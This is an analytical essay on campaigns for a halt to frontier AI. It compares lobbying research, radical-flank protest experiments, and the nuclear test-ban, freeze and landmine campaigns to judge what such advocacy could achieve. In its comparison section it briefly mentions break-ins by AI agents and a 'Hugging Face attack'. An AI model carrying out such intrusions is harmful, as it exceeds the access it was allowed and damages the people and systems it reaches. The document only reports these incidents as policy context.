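One reason is that most sides included both rich and poor groups. Telephone companies, for example, paid for a campaign to abolish a 3% tax and recruited consumer groups to put "a human face" on it. A rich side also tended to attract rich opponents. One side had a very large advantage in resources on only 19 issues. That side won six of the seven times it defended existing policy, but got the change it wanted only five times out of twelve.

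The president's position mattered more than money. Other things being equal, challengers had a 24% chance of getting some change within two years if the administration wasn't defending existing policy, and a 6% chance if it was. Having far more resources than their opponents raised challengers' chances from 17% to 32%, but that advantage was gone after four years. These estimates are rough because the statistical model leaves most of the variation in challengers' success unexplained. They still suggest that President Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle to a ban than the $125 million Leading the Future raised.

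A sympathetic president can also help a poorly funded group win. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a dispute over a measure to allow cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa. The American drug companies' trade association opposed it, while its supporters included ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists or paid staff. Congress dropped the measure, and President Clinton then introduced it by executive order.

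In her review of the book, Yackee (2010) stresses that it also counts blocking an unwanted change as influence. Supporters of AI regulation had the advantage of defending existing policy, which left states free to legislate, and this helps to explain the 99–1 Senate vote against a moratorium on state AI laws. A group that wants a federal halt has to overcome the same advantage.

Later research qualifies the finding about money. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares it with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of the most powerful interest groups did affect which policies the government adopted. Both findings can be right if a small top tier of groups has influence while the total resources on each side cancel out. Existing policy also reflects the victories of past lobbyists, as Baumgartner and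 colleagues point out, so money may have had its effect before their study began.

Experiments give reason for caution about how well briefings work. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four field experiments, run with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, on whether lobbyists' policy expertise influenced legislators. They found no effect. ControlAI's task was different, though, because it introduced most politicians to an unfamiliar subject and asked them for a signature rather than a vote.

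### Radical demands and radical tactics

Even if MIRI persuades few people to support a halt, it could affect how people see groups with smaller demands, such as Encode. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, meaning a change in support for moderate groups caused by more radical groups in the same movement. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable by contrast, or they might discredit everyone who shares their cause.

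In the 1980s, Herbert Haines studied the American civil rights movement and found that moderate organisations received much more outside funding as radical ones grew. But it is hard to separate cause from effect in historical cases, since a group may turn radical because the moderates are already getting most of the attention.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the idea with two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one. The description of the second group was always the same, but the description of the first had four versions. The first group demanded either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animal products, and it either held peaceful marches or used radical tactics such as blocking traffic, pouring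 animal blood over delivery trucks and, in some cases, advocating violence.

The second experiment, with 1,656 people, did the same for climate groups. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

The table shows average support for the second, moderate group. The figures for demands are approximate because they were calculated by assuming that equal numbers of people read each version.

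| What people read about the first group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics | 5.0 | 69 |
| Radical tactics | 5.3 | 73 |
| Moderate demands | about 5.1 | about 71 |
| Radical demands | about 5.1 | about 71 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates in both experiments, but the effect was small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical demands had no significant effect on that support. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements.

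In the animal rights experiment, radical demands cut support for the group that made them from 4.5 to 2.5, about twice the loss that radical tactics caused.

MIRI makes a radical demand but uses moderate tactics, such as publishing books, testifying to legislators and drafting treaties. ControlAI's approach is similar, and even PauseAI's marches are peaceful. If these results apply to AI, MIRI's demand for a halt reduces its public support without making moderate groups more popular. But Simpson and colleagues tested members of the public, and legislators may react differently because they have to choose between specific proposals. A senator who has just seen a bill to ban superintelligence might well regard the Frontier Act as a compromise, even if most voters see no connection between the two.

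The evidence about radical tactics is also mixed. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Disruptive protests reduced support for the protesters and for climate policies, and did not increase support for a more moderate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports one experiment on a British campaign and one on an American campaign. Radicals increased support for moderates in the British experiment, but only reduced support for themselves in the American one.

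Studies of real protests are also inconclusive. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polling by Ostarek and colleagues around a wave of protests by the disruptive British group Just Stop Oil. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The fund supports climate activism, so it has an interest in the result. Other news could also have contributed to the rise.

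*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the disruptive group Last Generation increased, comments on left-leaning sites became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future, and those on right-leaning sites became less favourable. These opposite shifts did not appear over longer periods.

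Simpson and colleagues point out that opponents can weaken any benefit to moderates by presenting the whole movement as one group. Moderate AI groups therefore have a reason to keep some distance from MIRI.

### Nuclear weapons: advisers and protesters

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb tried to limit its use from inside the Manhattan Project. In June 1945 a committee led by the physicist James Franck urged the American government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. The government rejected the advice. Another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, had left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and the work continued without him.

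Rotblat later helped found the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists first met in 1957. The conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War for private discussions. Many participants advised their governments but attended as individuals, so Pugwash had access to governments without being part of them.

The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests needed both advisers and protesters. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive fallout. Campaign groups such as SANE in the United States made fallout a public issue, and the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Government scientists from East and West worked on how to detect secret tests. In 1962 participants in the Pugwash conferences proposed sealed, automatic earthquake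 monitors, and that December the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy a version of the idea.

Insiders also opposed the ban. Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, argued that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests. The American and Soviet governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but permitted them underground.

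Historians emphasise different causes. Lawrence Wittner's history of the disarmament movement, *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, gives much of the credit to public protest, while Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) stresses the scientists who carried ideas between the two governments. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders. These explanations are compatible, because the protests and the crisis gave leaders reasons to agree, and the scientists helped them work out which agreements they could check.

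The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty removed most of the fallout, and much of the protest faded with it. Both superpowers conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s depended much more on outsiders. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. As many as a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and voters in nine of ten states approved freeze measures that year. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. Less than a month later, it voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze, and the two countries never adopted it.

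That is a warning for ControlAI, because legislators who endorsed a halt in principle soon voted for a new weapon. But the campaign may have influenced President Reagan. Wittner credits the wider peace movement with softening his policy, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that it helped bring his administration to arms talks in 1982. Other historians give more weight to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union's economic problems and, above all, Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and agreed with Reagan in 1987 to abolish a class of missiles.

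Outsiders also did some technical work that their government would not do. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake monitors near the main Soviet test site. Gorbachev's scientific adviser, Evgeny Velikhov, helped arrange it. The project showed that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitors on its territory. MIRI's research on how governments could verify a halt has a similar purpose, but MIRI has no comparable partner in China.

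### The treaty against landmines

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. A common estimate at the time was that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year, many of them civilians in countries where the fighting had ended.

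The campaign to ban landmines first worked through United Nations talks, where any country could block an agreement, and those talks produced only tighter restrictions. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, unexpectedly invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. This let the willing countries write a strict treaty without first persuading the others, and 122 of them signed it. The United States wanted exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and stayed out when the negotiators refused. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

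The political scientist Richard Price argues in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) that campaigners put landmines on the agenda and made them shameful, so that governments had to justify keeping them. But the campaigners also had help from people with military experience. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study, endorsed by serving and retired officers, that questioned the military value of mines. Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded American forces in the Gulf War, joined other retired generals in publicly urging President Clinton to accept a ban. Like Evan Hubinger's public agreement with Jacob Coxon in 2026, their support made the campaigners' claims harder to dismiss.

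The end of the Cold War also helped the campaign by reducing the military pressure to keep mines. Diana, Princess of Wales, drew worldwide attention to the victims when she walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in January 1997, and she died the day before the final negotiations began. But the treaty is hard to explain without Axworthy's decision, because the campaign would probably have spent more years in the deadlocked talks if no government had been willing to host the negotiations and set a deadline.

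Members of the treaty destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost stopped. The treaty also changed the conduct of some countries that refused to join. The United States, for example, hardly used anti-personnel mines in the two decades after the treaty. Fear of an enemy has since weakened the ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

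### How well the comparisons fit AI

| | Nuclear weapons | Landmines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Military contracts but no consumer market | Very low; many mines cost only a few dollars | Very high, with customers across the economy |
| Builders | Two superpowers held nearly all warheads in the 1980s | More than 50 countries had made them | A few leading companies, mostly in the United States and China |
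| Detecting breaches | Large tests are easy to detect; small underground ones were hard | Single mines are easy to hide, but their use leaves victims | Large data centres are hard to hide; research on algorithms is easy to hide |
| Harm already visible | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and fallout | Thousands of casualties a year | Break-ins by AI agents, but no catastrophe |

AI's commercial value weakens the comparisons with landmines and nuclear weapons. Governments could give up landmines without losing much, and nuclear weapons had no ordinary customers to defend them. A halt to frontier AI would deprive companies and their customers of future products, and those companies would have money and the advantage of defending existing policy.

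AI is much closer to nuclear weapons than to landmines in its number of builders. The landmine treaty could save lives without the major powers, because each country that gave up its mines made its own fields safer. A superintelligence ban would not protect its members in this way if the United States or China stayed out, which is why MIRI's draft agreement begins with those two countries.

ControlAI's work in Britain and Canada looks more like the landmine campaign. A government such as Canada's could again host negotiations and embarrass countries that refused to join. But the United States and China could ignore the embarrassment as long as each feared losing a race to the other. Russia's neighbours similarly abandoned the landmine ban when they felt threatened.

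The nuclear test ban is the most useful precedent for the problem of detecting violations. Governments banned the tests they could reliably monitor and left the others legal, and the weapons kept improving. An AI agreement could leave a similar gap by limiting large training runs but not research on algorithms.

The lack of visible harm is probably the campaigners' greatest disadvantage. Protesters in the 1950s could measure radioactive strontium in children's teeth, and landmine campaigners could bring survivors to meet officials, but nobody died in the Hugging Face attack. If the first serious AI failure would be as destructive as MIRI expects, its supporters also can't count on an event like the Cuban missile crisis, which frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev without destroying their governments.
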